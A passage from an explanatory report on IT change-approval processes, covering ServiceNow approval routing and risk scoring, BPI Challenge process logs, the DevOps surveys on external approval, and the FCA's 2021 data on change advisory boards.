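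Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a dose voluntarily. This doesn't prove that voluntary checks work better, because the nurses who made them may have been more careful in general. But the difference between the two studies suggests that requiring a second person won't achieve much if that person only confirms what the first has said. Approvers of IT changes may find it even harder to judge independently, because they often have no correct answer to check a change against, as a nurse does with a prescription.

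### What process logs show about approvals

Process software records each step with the time it happened, and some organisations have released these logs for research. The 2020 BPI Challenge, a contest in analysing such logs, used travel-expense records from Eindhoven University of Technology. One of its logs covers 10,500 expense claims for domestic trips from 2017 and 2018. An employee's claim normally goes to the travel administration, then the budget owner and finally the employee's supervisor. If the budget owner and the supervisor are the same person, the university skips one of the two steps.

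| Who decided | Approvals | Rejections | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 8,202 | 952 | 10.4% |
| Budget owner | 2,820 | 59 | 2.0% |
| Supervisor | 10,131 | 293 | 2.8% |

The administration made 73% of the rejections in the table. It sees each claim first and sends some back, so the managers receive claims that have already passed one check. A supervisor might then reject few claims because little was left to find or because they never read them, and the rejection share can't distinguish between the two. Clerks and supervisors may also check for different things, since a clerk can look for a missing receipt while a supervisor is better placed to judge whether the trip was necessary.

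A rejection doesn't prove that the approver caught an error, because the log doesn't record whether the claim was wrong. Employees made 11,531 submissions for the 10,500 claims, so at least 1,031 were repeats. The university handled 10,044 payments, so most of the rejected claims were probably paid in the end. Some rejections may have corrected an amount, while others may only have sent an employee to look for a receipt. To estimate a catch rate, the university would have to check a random sample of the claims that each role approved and of those it rejected.

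The log also can't show whether the four-eyes rule held, because the university removed staff names before publishing it. An outside researcher can see that a budget owner and a supervisor both approved a claim but can't confirm that they were different people.

For the 2014 contest, Rabobank, a Dutch bank, supplied records that are closer to IT change control. Its change file has 30,275 rows, with one row for each component that a change affected. The fields include whether the change was an emergency, whether it needed approval from the change advisory board, and how many incidents the bank linked to it. The file doesn't record the board's decisions, so researchers can't calculate a rejection rate from it. They could compare the incidents linked to changes that needed the board's approval with those linked to other changes. But if the bank sent its riskier changes to the board, those changes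 could cause more incidents even if the board had stopped many bad ones.

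## How ServiceNow routes a change for approval

Rabobank's file shows whether each change needed the board's approval, but not how the bank decided that. In ServiceNow's software, rules usually determine this. A change request is a database record with a field that shows its progress, and each approver gets a separate approval record. Customers can reconfigure nearly all of this, so two companies with the same software may send the same change to different people.

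### From draft to closure

ServiceNow's *State model and transitions* (2026) lists eight states for a change request: New, Assess, Authorize, Scheduled, Implement, Review, Closed and Canceled. A request starts in New, as a draft that the engineer can edit as often as she likes. To submit it, she clicks "Request Approval". ServiceNow's *Change Management Process Guide* (2022), in a version posted by Washington State's technology agency, lists 18 fields that she must fill in first, including the implementation, test and backout plans. The guide mentions no automatic check of the contents, so she could presumably submit a backout plan that reads "undo the change".

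Technical reviewers approve the details in the Assess state. In Authorize, the change managers and the board settle the dates and give final authorisation. The request then waits in Scheduled until its planned start. The engineer moves it to Implement when she begins work and to Review when she finishes. In Review, she records whether the change was successful, successful with issues or unsuccessful, and then closes the request.

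ITIL's three classes of change take different routes through these states. A normal change goes through all of them except Canceled. A standard change skips Assess and Authorize, the two states that create approval records, and an emergency change skips only Assess. The process guide also lets engineers file an emergency change after making it, with planned dates in the past, and move it straight to Review. This records the change without requiring approval before it is made. The guide recommends that the change management team then find out why the change couldn't wait.

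### One record for each approver

ServiceNow stores approval records in a table called sysapproval_approver. Each record has a state, such as Requested, Approved, Rejected or No Longer Required. At first an approval record could point only to a task, the general type of record that includes change requests, but ServiceNow later extended approvals to records of any kind. An AI assistant for approvers now reads the same table, according to ServiceNow's *Approval assistance AI agent* (2025).

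In older installations, an approval rule can create these records. The software goes through a list of rules until one matches the request, and that rule determines the approvers. ServiceNow's *Approval engines* (2026) recommends flows instead. A flow is a series of automatic steps. The Ask for Approval step creates the records and then waits, much as a process engine waits at a user task.

When a step requires approval from a group, each member gets a record, and an administrator chooses how their answers combine. ServiceNow's *Approval* (2025) describes settings under which everyone must approve, the first response determines the outcome, or a single approval is enough even if others reject the request. Flows can also require a set number or percentage of approvals.

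This setting can matter more than the number of approvers. Suppose five people each catch 50% of bad requests and stop 4.2% of good ones, the same rates as the gate in the opening section. If they judge independently and all of them answer, the group's rates are as follows.

| Setting | Catch rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must approve, and one rejection stops the request | 97% | 19% |
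| The first response decides | 50% | 4.2% |
| One approval is enough, whatever the others answer | 3% | Almost 0% |

Under the last setting, adding approvers makes a bad request more likely to pass, because it is approved if just one person misses the fault. The middle row assumes that the first person to respond is as careful as the others, which may be optimistic.

A change can also go ahead without approval because an approver is missing. Under OASIS's specification, a task with no eligible person waits for an administrator, but in ServiceNow's older workflows, a group approval counts as approved if nobody has selected a group. ServiceNow also warns that a workflow may skip an approval step if the approver is missing, invalid or inactive. The newer Ask for Approval step creates records even for inactive users by default, so a request may wait for someone who has left the company. A due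 date can end the wait, but the administrator has to choose its effect carefully because one option is automatic approval.

Access rules limit who can answer an approval request. In *How to get the sys_id for sysapproval_approver table from a particular change*, a question on ServiceNow's user forum, Slava describes trying to approve a change through a service account (an account for software). The server reported success, but the approval's state remained Requested. A reply explains that under the default rule, only the approver, a delegate or an approval administrator can change that state.

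### Rejection and resubmission

When an approver rejects a normal or emergency change, the request returns to the New state. The process guide requires a comment explaining a service owner's rejection. The engineer can then correct the request and resubmit it, or change its class if, for example, the approver thought it wasn't an emergency. She can't change the class while approvals are pending.

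Another forum thread, *Change request approvals unexpectedly reverting to 'Requested' following rejection* (2018), reports that after one person rejected a change, the approval records of the others in the group switched to No Longer Required. When the user requested approval again, the software created new records, as expected, but also reset the old ones to Requested. Some approvers would therefore have had two open records for one request, though the fault may have come from one company's configuration.

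An engineer can also withdraw her own request. If she notices during Assess that she forgot to list a second firewall, she can select "Revert to New", which cancels all pending approvals and restarts the workflow. ServiceNow describes this as a manual action for the submitter, so a company shouldn't assume that every edit restarts approval. If people can edit a plan after someone has approved it, the approval may apply to text that has since changed. At Stanford University IT, approvers can't edit a request and must reject it if it needs any adjustment. This takes longer but gives the change owner a reason to submit a corrected version.

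### How a policy chooses the approvers

Companies needed workflows and business rules to tailor their change approvals until ServiceNow's Madrid release introduced approval policies, which administrators can configure through forms. A policy takes inputs, such as the risk and state of the request or details of the affected system, and tests them against conditions called decisions. If a condition is true, the policy applies the matching approval definition, which automatically approves the change, automatically rejects it, or specifies whom to ask for approval. An administrator can set the policy to apply only the first matching decision or all of them, according to ServiceNow's *Create change approval policies* (2025).

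Occhialin, a ServiceNow employee, describes the software's default policy for normal changes. In Assess, ServiceNow requests approval from the assignment group, the team responsible for the change. In Authorize, it requests approval from the board if the risk is moderate or high. If the risk is low, the team's manager gives the final approval instead. If the manager already approved the change in Assess, ServiceNow skips the second approval and moves the request straight to Scheduled.

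Any member of the team can approve the change in Assess. Read literally, that includes the engineer who wrote the request. *Modern Change Management*, a ServiceNow guide by Caelan last updated in July 2025, recommends a peer other than the person assigned to the change, so a company that wants the four-eyes rule should check that its setup enforces this. The guide also recommends sending only high-risk changes to the board, whereas the supplied policy sends moderate-risk changes too. It discourages companies from adding approvers just to inform them of upcoming work. A shared calendar can do that, and extra approvers make it less clear who is accountable.

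Companies can also set up change models, which give a particular kind of work its own states, flows and policies. ServiceNow's *Change models* (2026) lists models for cloud infrastructure and software deployment, in addition to ITIL's three classes. One model, Change Registration, captures changes from an external system and requires no approvals. ServiceNow's *DevOps change models* explains that a deployment pipeline, the software that builds and releases new versions, can specify a model when it creates a change request. A company should therefore restrict which models its pipelines may use, because a pipeline could otherwise select Change Registration and bypass approval.

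### How the software rates risk

The supplied policy uses the risk field to decide whether the board sees a normal change, so whoever sets that field partly controls which changes the board sees. In the process guide, the engineer selects the risk level herself after considering questions such as how complex the change is and how many users it affects.

The software can calculate the risk level from the engineer's answers to a questionnaire. It multiplies each answer by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. In ServiceNow's *Define risk assessments* (2026), a total of 7 exceeds the threshold of 6 for moderate risk. If the engineer lowered one answer enough to reduce the total to 5, the change would count as low risk and would no longer go to the board. Caelan acknowledges that teams can "game" questionnaires and recommends replacing subjective questions with data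 where possible. Stanford University IT's *Change Impacts and Risks* describes a five-question calculator that Stanford has used so that its board can concentrate on the two highest risk levels.

Risk conditions use data the company already has. For example, a condition might set the risk to high whenever a change affects a critical service. ServiceNow's *Add or modify risk and impact conditions* (2026) explains that the software checks the conditions in order and applies only the first one that matches. If an administrator put "all firewall rules are low risk" above "changes to critical services are high risk", a firewall rule for a critical service would get the low rating.

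Another method combines a change's likely impact with the team's record. Caelan describes a change success score that runs from 0 to 850 and starts at 500. By default, a successful change adds 3 points, a successful change with issues subtracts 2 and an unsuccessful change subtracts 5. Each incident caused by a change subtracts another 2 to 10 points, depending on severity. Scores of 700 or more count as "Excellent", and Caelan suggests automatic approval for teams at that level.

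These weights favour teams that make many changes. A team with no failures needs 67 changes to rise from 500 to 700. If one change in five is unsuccessful but none causes a recorded incident, the team gains an average of 1.4 points per change:

$$0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 5 = 1.4$$

It would reach "Excellent" after about 143 changes, despite a change fail rate of 20%. A company that approves changes automatically on this basis should also check the fail rate. Caelan warns that the resulting risk rating may also mislead for teams that make few changes.

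The last method, Risk Intelligence, uses machine learning to predict risk from past changes and needs at least 10,000 records. Caelan says that testing and customer evidence show high accuracy, but gives no figures, and concedes that the results are harder to explain. When a company uses several methods together, the software applies the highest rating by default, so a condition that returns high risk overrides a lower rating from an engineer's questionnaire answers.

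### Schedule conflicts and approval without a person

Conflict detection compares a change's planned dates with other changes to the same component, with maintenance windows, when the company prefers changes to happen, and with blackout windows, when it forbids them. ServiceNow's *Create blackout and maintenance schedules in Change Management* explains that the check also covers related components, which it finds through the configuration management database. The check would therefore miss the unregistered finance spreadsheet in the earlier database upgrade. A conflict doesn't necessarily stop a change. Partners HealthCare's *HOWTO*, a help page for staff of an American hospital group, advises them to discuss conflicts with the people concerned and adds that ServiceNow won't prevent them from going ahead. A company can, however, use a policy to reject conflicting changes or send them to a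 person.

For standard changes, an engineer proposes a template, and the change management team reviews it and adds it to a catalogue. Engineers can then create requests from the template but can't edit its pre-filled text. The process guide recommends monitoring how often the resulting changes fail and withdrawing templates that cause trouble. Caelan points out that standard changes have no governance at the time of the work. Engineers can still use a template in June that was approved in March, even if the affected system is having an outage. For such cases, Caelan suggests a low-risk change model whose policy approves changes automatically in ordinary conditions but involves a person during an outage or blackout.

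A policy can also base its decision on test results. In Occhialin's example, the policy approves a change because every test for the affected service has finished and passed. According to Caelan, a model for software deployments can also consider the code changes, related work items and security scan results. The approval is only as good as these checks, so the policy will approve a faulty change every time if no test covers the fault.

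### One firewall rule on three paths

Suppose an engineer, rather than an agent, requests the opening example's firewall rule, which lets the order system reach its database. Her network team has six members, including the manager, and the board has eight. The company uses the supplied policy for normal changes and accepts the first response from each group.

If the company treats the rule as a standard change, she selects a template for opening one port between two internal machines and enters the addresses and dates. The request moves directly to the Scheduled state. The software notifies the service owner but creates no approval records.

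If the same rule is submitted as a low-risk normal change, it first goes to her team, and each of the six members gets an approval record. If a colleague answers first, the manager gets another record in the Authorize state. If the manager answers first, the software skips that state.

Now suppose the database also holds payment details, and a risk condition sets the risk to high. The six team members again get records in Assess. After one of them approves, all eight board members get records in Authorize.

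| | Standard | Normal, low risk | Normal, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change requests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual approval records in Assess | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Individual approval records in Authorize | 0 | 1, or 0 if the manager has already approved | 8 |
| Approvals needed for this request | 0 | 2, or 1 if the manager answers first | 2 |

The two normal changes also produce group approval records, which Packt's *Approvals*, a chapter in a book on ServiceNow, places in a separate table.

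If the engineer mistakenly enters a rule that admits traffic from any address, the standard path doesn't require anyone to read it before it takes effect, so the template would need to restrict which addresses she can enter. On the low-risk path, the manager may be the only person who checks the rule. The high-risk path creates 14 individual records, but approval from two people can be enough, and neither has to be a security specialist.

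Caelan's guide lists standard firewall rule changes as an example of low-risk work, but also says firewall changes would usually need the security team's approval. The company could add a decision that requires the security team's approval for every firewall rule change. It would also have to set the policy to apply all matching decisions, because otherwise the software could stop at the first match without requesting that approval.

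### What the records contain

The approval record identifies the approver and the answer, and the request's activity log can show approvals, rejections and comments as they occur. A separate table, Applied Change Policies, records which policy and decision applied to a change and when. Auditors need this table to interpret automatic approvals, because a policy approves a change in the name of a specified user. Occhialin suggests using the product owner, whose name would then appear on the approval record even though they had never seen the change. Caelan says that automatic approvals under these policies satisfy regulatory requirements, but doesn't say which ones.

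ServiceNow's *Process a change request* (2025) lists 14 fields that approvers can see if they don't have access to the change request. These include the implementation and backout plans but not the test plan, although the process guide requires the engineer to write one. Caelan recommends giving approvers access to the full request. Even with full access, the documented log records approvers' answers and comments but not which parts of the request they opened.

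The record doesn't show when the review began either, because a ServiceNow approval goes from Requested to Approved without the in-progress state that OASIS's human task has.

A company can calculate its change fail rate from the outcome that the engineer records in Review. But she is judging her own change, and her answer affects her team's success score and perhaps whether its next changes need a person's approval. She therefore has a reason to choose "successful" in doubtful cases. The company can partly check her answers by matching changes against later incidents.

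Caelan claims that approval policies can "dramatically increase" the speed of change. This is the vendor's own claim, and the guide doesn't report how long approvals take, what share of changes customers approve automatically, or how often those changes fail.

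## What the DevOps surveys found about external approval, 2014 to 2020

Surveys of software teams published from 2014 onwards provide some of the evidence missing from ServiceNow's guides. They grew out of DevOps, a movement that promotes cooperation between the people who write software and the people who run it, as well as automated tests and small, frequent releases. Their best-known finding is that external approval, by a board or manager outside the team, slows a team down without making its changes more reliable.

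Most of the results rest on four measures of a team's performance. Deployment frequency is how often the team releases software. Lead time is how long it takes for code to run in the live system after a developer commits it to the shared codebase. Restore time is how long the team takes to repair the service after an incident. The fourth measure is the change fail rate.

### What each survey reported

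Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* drew on more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. Its contributors included Nicole Forsgren, then a business-school professor; Jez Humble, a software consultant; and Gene Kim, who had helped develop the IT Process Institute's first study of IT controls. The participants were volunteers, and 57% said they had adopted or were adopting DevOps practices.

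The researchers combined deployment frequency, lead time and restore time into a single score for IT performance. They left out the change fail rate because it didn't correlate significantly with the other three. Teams that needed external approval to deploy had lower scores, and teams that reviewed their own code had higher ones. External approval made no difference to restore times and had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". The lower scores must therefore have come from slower delivery.

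Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), in *Accelerate*, drew on four years of surveys, with over 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organisations. Respondents rated statements about their work on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (Warne, 2019, *Book review*). Forsgren and colleagues reported that external approval correlated with slower delivery and slower repairs, but not with the change fail rate. They concluded that external approval does not make live systems more stable and is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

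The next survey came from DORA, a research group that Forsgren led and that had become part of Google Cloud. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people and used the four measures to sort them into elite, high, medium and low performers. It also introduced two new scales for approval, one for heavyweight processes and one for clear processes. A heavyweight process requires an external body or a senior manager to approve significant changes. In a clear process, people know the steps and are confident of getting their changes through in good time. Respondents with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite.

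The figure of 2.6 is less damning than it sounds, because at least two-thirds of the respondents with heavyweight approval were not low performers. Low performers made up 12% of the sample, so their share was at most 12% among respondents without heavyweight approval and at most about 31% (2.6 times 12%) among those with it. The low performers typically took one to six months to get code into use. A board that meets weekly adds days to this, so it could explain only a small part of the delay.

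The 1.8 figure has a different weakness. DORA's scale for a clear process includes confidence in timely approval, and elite performers are by definition teams that deliver quickly, so the two would be correlated even if clarity had no effect. A clear process can also be heavyweight, since everyone in a company may know exactly how to get a change past a slow board. DORA suggests that explaining an existing process better is already an improvement.

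By then Puppet was publishing a separate series. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, with more than 2,400 participants, distinguishes two styles of approval. Orthodox approval involves a committee, several levels of management, fixed windows for changes, and a rule that the person who requests a change may not implement it. In adaptive approval, the team that does the work approves changes, reviews them afterwards, and can earn approval in advance by showing that a change is safe. A company can use both styles at once.

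Of the firms with highly orthodox approval, 83% had a very inefficient change process, compared with 9% of firms with little orthodox approval. But much of this ninefold gap follows from how the two measures were defined. Firms scored higher on efficiency for needing only one approval, making changes wait less than two weeks and spending little time on documentation. A firm that requires approval from several levels of management automatically fails the first criterion.

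A second score, implementation success, is more informative, but it combines the change failure rate with deployment frequency, so releasing rarely also lowers a firm's score. Puppet and CircleCI sorted respondents' firms into four groups.

| Group | Orthodox approval | Automated testing and deployment | Implementation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering driven | Low | High | Highest |
| Ad hoc | Low | Low | Good |
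| Operationally mature | High | High | Low |
| Governance focused | High | Low | Very low |

In the 2020 data, both groups with little orthodox approval did better than both groups with a lot of it, whether or not they automated their work. But the groups also differed in company size. In the ad hoc group, 57% of respondents worked at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, while 40% of those in the governance-focused group worked at firms with more than 5,000. The operationally mature firms also often evaded their own procedures by approving changes without proper consideration or bypassing approval altogether, so their poor results may be weak evidence about boards that review changes properly.

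People in those same firms were more convinced than people in the other three groups that their change process worked. Puppet and CircleCI suggest this may be because people who have put a lot of effort into a procedure, and have the documents to show for it, tend to believe it has improved things.

### Conflicting statements about stability

The publications are inconsistent about how external approval affects stability. In 2019, DORA wrote that earlier research had found heavyweight approval to be "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means that companies with more approval had fewer failures. In the next paragraph, DORA reports no evidence that formal approval is associated with a lower failure rate and calls this consistent with earlier research. It cites the 2014 report for both statements.

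The wording of *Accelerate* may explain the error. Forsgren and colleagues wrote that external approvals were "negatively correlated with lead time", which would literally mean that changes arrived sooner with approval. They plainly meant the opposite, since they went on to say that approval slows things down. They seem to have used "negatively correlated" to mean "associated with worse results". If DORA's sentence uses the phrase in the same way, it means that approval goes with more failures, but the 2014 report found a negligible reduction. DORA's sentence is best left out of the argument on both sides.

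The 2014 and 2018 findings disagree more substantially about restore time. External approval had no impact on it in 2014 but was associated with slower repairs in 2018. *Accelerate* included three further years of data, so the relationship may have appeared only in the later surveys, or may have been too weak for the first one to detect. A real effect is plausible because a repair is often itself a change, and if a board must approve it, the outage lasts until the board answers. A company with a working emergency route wouldn't have this problem, so the effect may depend less on the board than on the arrangements for bypassing it.

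Forsgren and colleagues found no correlation between external approval and change fail rate, so the claim that external approval is worse than no process at all must rest on speed and restore time. A team without an approval step automatically avoids the wait, and it may also have less need for approval. The firms that Puppet and CircleCI classed as ad hoc ranked second of four groups in overall effectiveness. They were mostly small and probably faced less regulation, but they still relied heavily on manual review. A large bank would not become such a firm by abolishing its approval board.

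The comparison also leaves out an approval gate's other purposes, since none of the four measures covers responsibility, timing or the separation of roles. The research firm Forrester makes a related point in *The New Change Management*, which rejects the idea that *Accelerate* disproved change management. Forrester reads *Accelerate* as comparing centralised with decentralised approval and leaving open whether a company needs a change process, and adds that any company that tracks failed changes already has such a process.

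### How much the missing correlation proves

The surveys' central finding is that companies with external approval did not report lower change fail rates. But in 2014, the fail rate didn't correlate with any specific practice that Puppet Labs measured, including automated testing and version control, which its report recommends. Concluding from the missing correlation that boards don't prevent failures would mean concluding the same about automated tests, which hardly anyone in the DevOps movement would accept. More likely, the surveys measured the fail rate poorly, or it depends on too many things for any one practice to show a clear effect.

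The answer options made small differences in fail rates hard to see. In 2019, DORA sorted fail rates into six ranges, the lowest from 0% to 15%. The gate in the opening section's invented example nearly halved the fail rate, from 4% to 2.1%, but a team that added it would have given the same answer before and after. The elite, high and medium groups, together almost nine-tenths of the sample, all had a median in the lowest range.

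Respondents also had to estimate their figures. An engineer may know roughly how often her team releases software but have little idea what share of last year's changes caused problems. Such errors tend to hide real correlations. Counting failures in change records, as Britain's financial regulator later did, reduces them.

Even with accurate figures, a comparison between companies could mislead, because companies with fragile systems have more reason to set up an approval board. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes at one company are bad and its board stops five of them. Five of the remaining 95 are bad, a failure rate of 5.3%. A second company has newer systems and no board, and five of its 100 changes are bad, a failure rate of 5%. A survey of such companies would show almost no relationship between boards and failures, even though the first company's board halves the number of bad changes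 that go live.

DORA wrote in 2019 that organisations often respond to problems with releases by adding process and heavier approval. If so, some companies with approval boards have them because their changes kept failing. DORA checked whether industry and company size affected performance. It found that companies with more than 5,000 employees did worse, which it attributed partly to heavyweight controls and partly to closely connected systems that can't be changed separately. But these checks wouldn't account for differences in fragility between companies of the same size and industry.

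DORA's design is cross-sectional: it questions people once and compares them with each other. Following the same companies before and after they abolished their approval boards would separate cause and effect better, but the researchers explain that companies won't risk their profits by joining a control group. They also report dramatic improvements within months at organisations they worked with. Those organisations were changing their testing, review and management at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing approvals.

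The respondents also weren't a random sample. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, a method called snowball sampling. It acknowledges that the sample is probably limited to organisations familiar with DevOps, but still gives a margin of error of 3%. That would be right for a random sample of that size, but it doesn't account for who chose to answer. Supporters of DevOps may be more likely to take part, and more likely to blame the board when a release is late. The link between approval and performance also had weaker statistical support than most of DORA's other results. It was significant at the customary 5% level, while most of the others were significant at the 0.1% level.

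Some of these doubts appear in the foreword to *Accelerate*, the book by Forsgren and colleagues. Martin Fowler, chief scientist at the consultancy ThoughtWorks, praised the analysis there but warned that the surveys capture subjective perceptions and wondered how well the sample reflects IT in general. He also admitted that the conclusions matched much of what he already advocated, and he wanted other teams to confirm them by other methods. A practising engineer was harsher in *A review of Accelerate*, calling the claim to have scientifically validated a set of practices questionable and the statistical language sloppy, but found most of the advice acceptable.

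Puppet sold automation software and Google sells cloud services, so both could gain if companies replaced manual approval with automated releases. But ServiceNow, whose product routes approvals, helped sponsor the 2020 report.

Forrester's own research partly confirms this. Sending every change to a board had no correlation with the change fail rate, availability or business results, but effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. If respondents judged effectiveness themselves, companies with few outages may simply have rated their procedures highly. Still, the two results are consistent if outcomes depend on how a company selects and checks its changes, and a board that reviews every change adds little to that.

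Despite these objections, the surveys provide modest but useful evidence that external approval adds time. Several sets of respondents also did not report the large improvement in reliability that would justify sending every change to a board. All of these surveys could still have missed the benefit of a board that catches a moderate share of bad changes, or one that works well only for the riskiest changes.

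### How waiting might cause failures

Beyond the null result, DORA argues that external approval can make failures more likely. It reasons that approval delays changes, delayed changes accumulate into larger releases, and larger releases are riskier.

*Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, an article Yates wrote for a company that sells deployment software, describes how this happens with a weekly board. A change that took an hour to write may wait up to 168 hours for the next meeting. If the team finishes two changes each working day in the meantime, ten are waiting when the board meets, and the company often releases them all in the same window.

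Part of the resulting increase in failures is a matter of counting. If each change has a 2% chance of breaking something, independently of the others, the chance that a release of *n* changes contains at least one bad change is

$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

This is 2% for a release with one change and 18% for a release with ten, but the total number of bad changes is the same, because the team has only grouped the changes into fewer releases.

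This can make a useful gate look harmful. Suppose the company in the opening section's example releases its approved changes in groups of ten. The gate has reduced the share of bad changes to 2.1%, but about 19% of the releases contain at least one. Without the gate, 4% of releases would fail if each change were released on its own. DORA asked respondents what percentage of changes "to production or released to users" led to degraded service. A respondent who counted releases rather than individual changes would report a fail rate nearly five times as high with the gate, even though it stopped half of the bad changes.

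Large releases also do harm. When a service breaks after a single change, engineers know where to look, but after ten changes the fault could lie in any of them or in a combination of two. Restoring the old version may also withdraw nine changes that were fine. Yates adds that reviewers read large changes less carefully and make fewer suggestions. He also cites the view of Chuck Rossi, who worked at Facebook, that deployments beyond a certain size are almost impossible to carry out successfully.

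In 2019, DORA tested whether more approvals lead to slower and larger releases, and whether those lead to higher fail rates. It reported that its data supported the whole sequence. This is hard to reconcile with *Accelerate*, which found no correlation between external approval and fail rates. If approval leads to larger releases and these fail more often, companies with external approval should have reported more failures. The effect may be too small to show up in the overall figures. Or boards may stop some bad changes, and this benefit may roughly cancel the harm from larger releases. In that case, a company could keep the benefit by getting approvals faster.

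The harm in this account comes from waiting, so it depends on how long approval takes. If a manager answers within an hour, changes have little time to accumulate. Yates suggests that a company with a weekly board could also hold a short daily session where one or two members handle low-risk and medium-risk changes. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that keeps preparing changes while earlier ones wait for an answer.

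DORA also describes a vicious cycle in which a company responds to a bad release by adding another approval, which lengthens the wait and makes the next release larger. If that release fails too, managers may conclude they need still more control. The cycle is plausible, but a survey that people answer only once can't track a company through it.

### Peer review and what remains for the board

DORA recommends peer review, automated tests, monitoring and fast repair instead of external approval. A network team could use all four for the firewall rule in the opening example. The team keeps its firewall rules as text in version control, a system that stores every edit and its author. An engineer adds the new rule, and a colleague reviews and approves the edit before it joins the shared version. Automated tests then check the rule. One test might reject any rule that opens the database to every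 address, even if the colleague has approved it. If the tests pass, software applies the rule to the firewall. Monitoring shows whether the order system has reconnected, and if something else breaks, the engineer restores the previous version.

This process still has an approval gate, but it comes earlier and the approver is close to the work. He sees one small change soon after its author wrote it, and he understands the network. DORA argues in its current guidance that people far from a change might not understand its implications. Yates describes board meetings in which members ask the same two questions about every item, whether it will cause downtime and whether there is a plan to undo it.

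Peer review can also separate duties, because someone other than the author approves the change and the version-control system logs it. According to Puppet and CircleCI, automated deployment, an independent reviewer and good logs are often enough to comply with regulations, although many auditors believe that regulations forbid the people who write code from deploying it. However, a colleague at the next desk may not be independent enough for the European Union's rules on financial firms.

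Peer review was one of the five strongest predictors of IT performance in 2014, but the performance score left out failed changes, and the change fail rate correlated with no specific practice. The evidence against boards has the same gap, so the surveys don't show that a colleague catches more bad changes than a board. The two may catch different faults, as in the database upgrade described earlier. Peer review can also cause delays. DORA found in 2019 that lead times among its best performers had risen from under an hour to between an hour and a day, and suggested that heavier code review and approval might be one reason.

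Fixing failed changes quickly may matter more than any check made beforehand. If a company makes 100 changes, 2% of them fail, and each failure takes 24 hours to fix, it has 48 hours of disruption. If each fix took one hour instead, it would have four hours of disruption at a 4% fail rate and 25 hours at a 25% fail rate. This is why Yates advises companies to work on restore time before the fail rate. The comparison only holds if a repair undoes the damage, as it does for a web page that won't load but not for leaked customer data or a payment to the wrong account. Changes that could cause that kind of harm still need a check before they take effect.

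DORA's current guidance advises teams to identify high-risk changes early and give them additional scrutiny. Yates would let a change skip the board if a colleague has reviewed it, it has passed its tests, it goes through an automated pipeline, and the team's recent failures have stayed within an agreed limit. These conditions resemble a ServiceNow approval policy. They also give teams a reason to improve their tests, since better tests help them avoid the board meeting.

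DORA sees three remaining tasks for the board: keeping teams informed of each other's work, helping them improve their delivery process, and advising on decisions that need agreement at a higher level. Forrester's research supports the first, because organisations adopting more flexible methods were especially likely to call their change process essential to coordination. The third covers questions that neither a colleague nor a test can settle, such as whether to launch a product on the promised date with a known fault or delay it by a month.

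## What change tickets, outage inquiries and risk scores show, 2019 to 2025

The DevOps surveys relied on people's estimates of how often their changes failed. IT departments also keep tickets that record individual changes and incidents, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used them for a review published in 2021. The FCA asked 23 firms for 18 figures each about their changes in 2019, and four more firms provided their full change and incident logs. The data covered more than a million changes.

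| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Incidents per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | Over 1 million | 1.6 |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8 |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5 |

Customers could notice only 14% of the incidents that followed a change, but changes caused 24% of all the incidents that firms classed as high severity.

These figures are less precise than they look. The FCA gives 13,767 incidents in its main text and nearly 20,000 in an annex, while 1.6% of a million would be 16,000. The extra logs may explain some of the difference. The counts also include only incidents that somebody linked to a change. Still, they come from working records, which the surveys didn't have.

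### How many bad changes the boards caught

Firms class a change as major if they consider it high risk or high impact, and they usually send major changes to a change advisory board (CAB). The FCA found that CABs approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. In some firms, the CAB didn't reject a single change all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism".

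An approval rate raises questions about how well boards catch bad changes, but it isn't enough to answer them. Suppose that boards reviewed every major change and approved exactly 90%, and that each incident marks one bad change. The 68,000 major changes that went ahead would then be 90% of about 75,560 requests, so the boards would have rejected about 7,560. The 2,600 incidents that followed would mean that boards approved 2,600 bad changes. To calculate the share of bad changes they caught, we would also need to know how many of the 7,560 rejected changes were bad, and we don't.

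| Share of rejected changes that were bad | Bad changes stopped | Catch rate | Fail rate if there had been no boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 3.8%, as if boards rejected at random | 290 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 1,510 | 37% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 3,780 | 59% | 8.4% |
| All | 7,560 | 74% | 13.4% |

Every row fits the FCA's figures. The last row is hard to believe, because it would mean that more than one in eight of the major changes engineers proposed were faulty. The row above it, in which boards were right in half of their rejections, is more plausible. In that case, boards cut the failure rate of major changes by more than half while approving nine out of ten requests.

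The upper limit on the catch rate falls as the approval rate rises. At 95% approval, the boards could have caught at most 58% of bad changes, and at 99%, at most 21%. A board that rejected nothing has a catch rate of zero if it reviewed at least one bad change. The approval rate determines the catch rate only in that case, and even then the board may have been useful. In the database upgrade described earlier, the board moved the work to another weekend and set a time for abandoning the attempt, which a log would show as an approval. The FCA suggests that many boards may act less as a check on quality than as "flight control", keeping changes from colliding.

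The result also depends on assumptions, because some major changes may never have reached a board and one bad change can cause several incidents. If the 2,600 incidents came from only 2,000 changes, for example, the upper limit would rise from 74% to 79%.

Major changes were more than twice as likely as other types to cause an incident, despite getting more scrutiny. This doesn't show that change approval boards were ineffective, because the gap might have been wider without them. Firms call a change major because they expect it to be risky, and participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the higher rate on the complexity of these changes and the difficulty of dividing them into smaller ones.

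Only 1.5% of emergency changes led to a new incident, even though they go through a faster and thinner approval process. This low rate doesn't show that the full process adds nothing, because the FCA offers two other possible explanations. An emergency change often responds to an incident that is already open, so staff may not record a new one if the repair fails. People may also take more care in an emergency. The data are not sufficient to separate these explanations.

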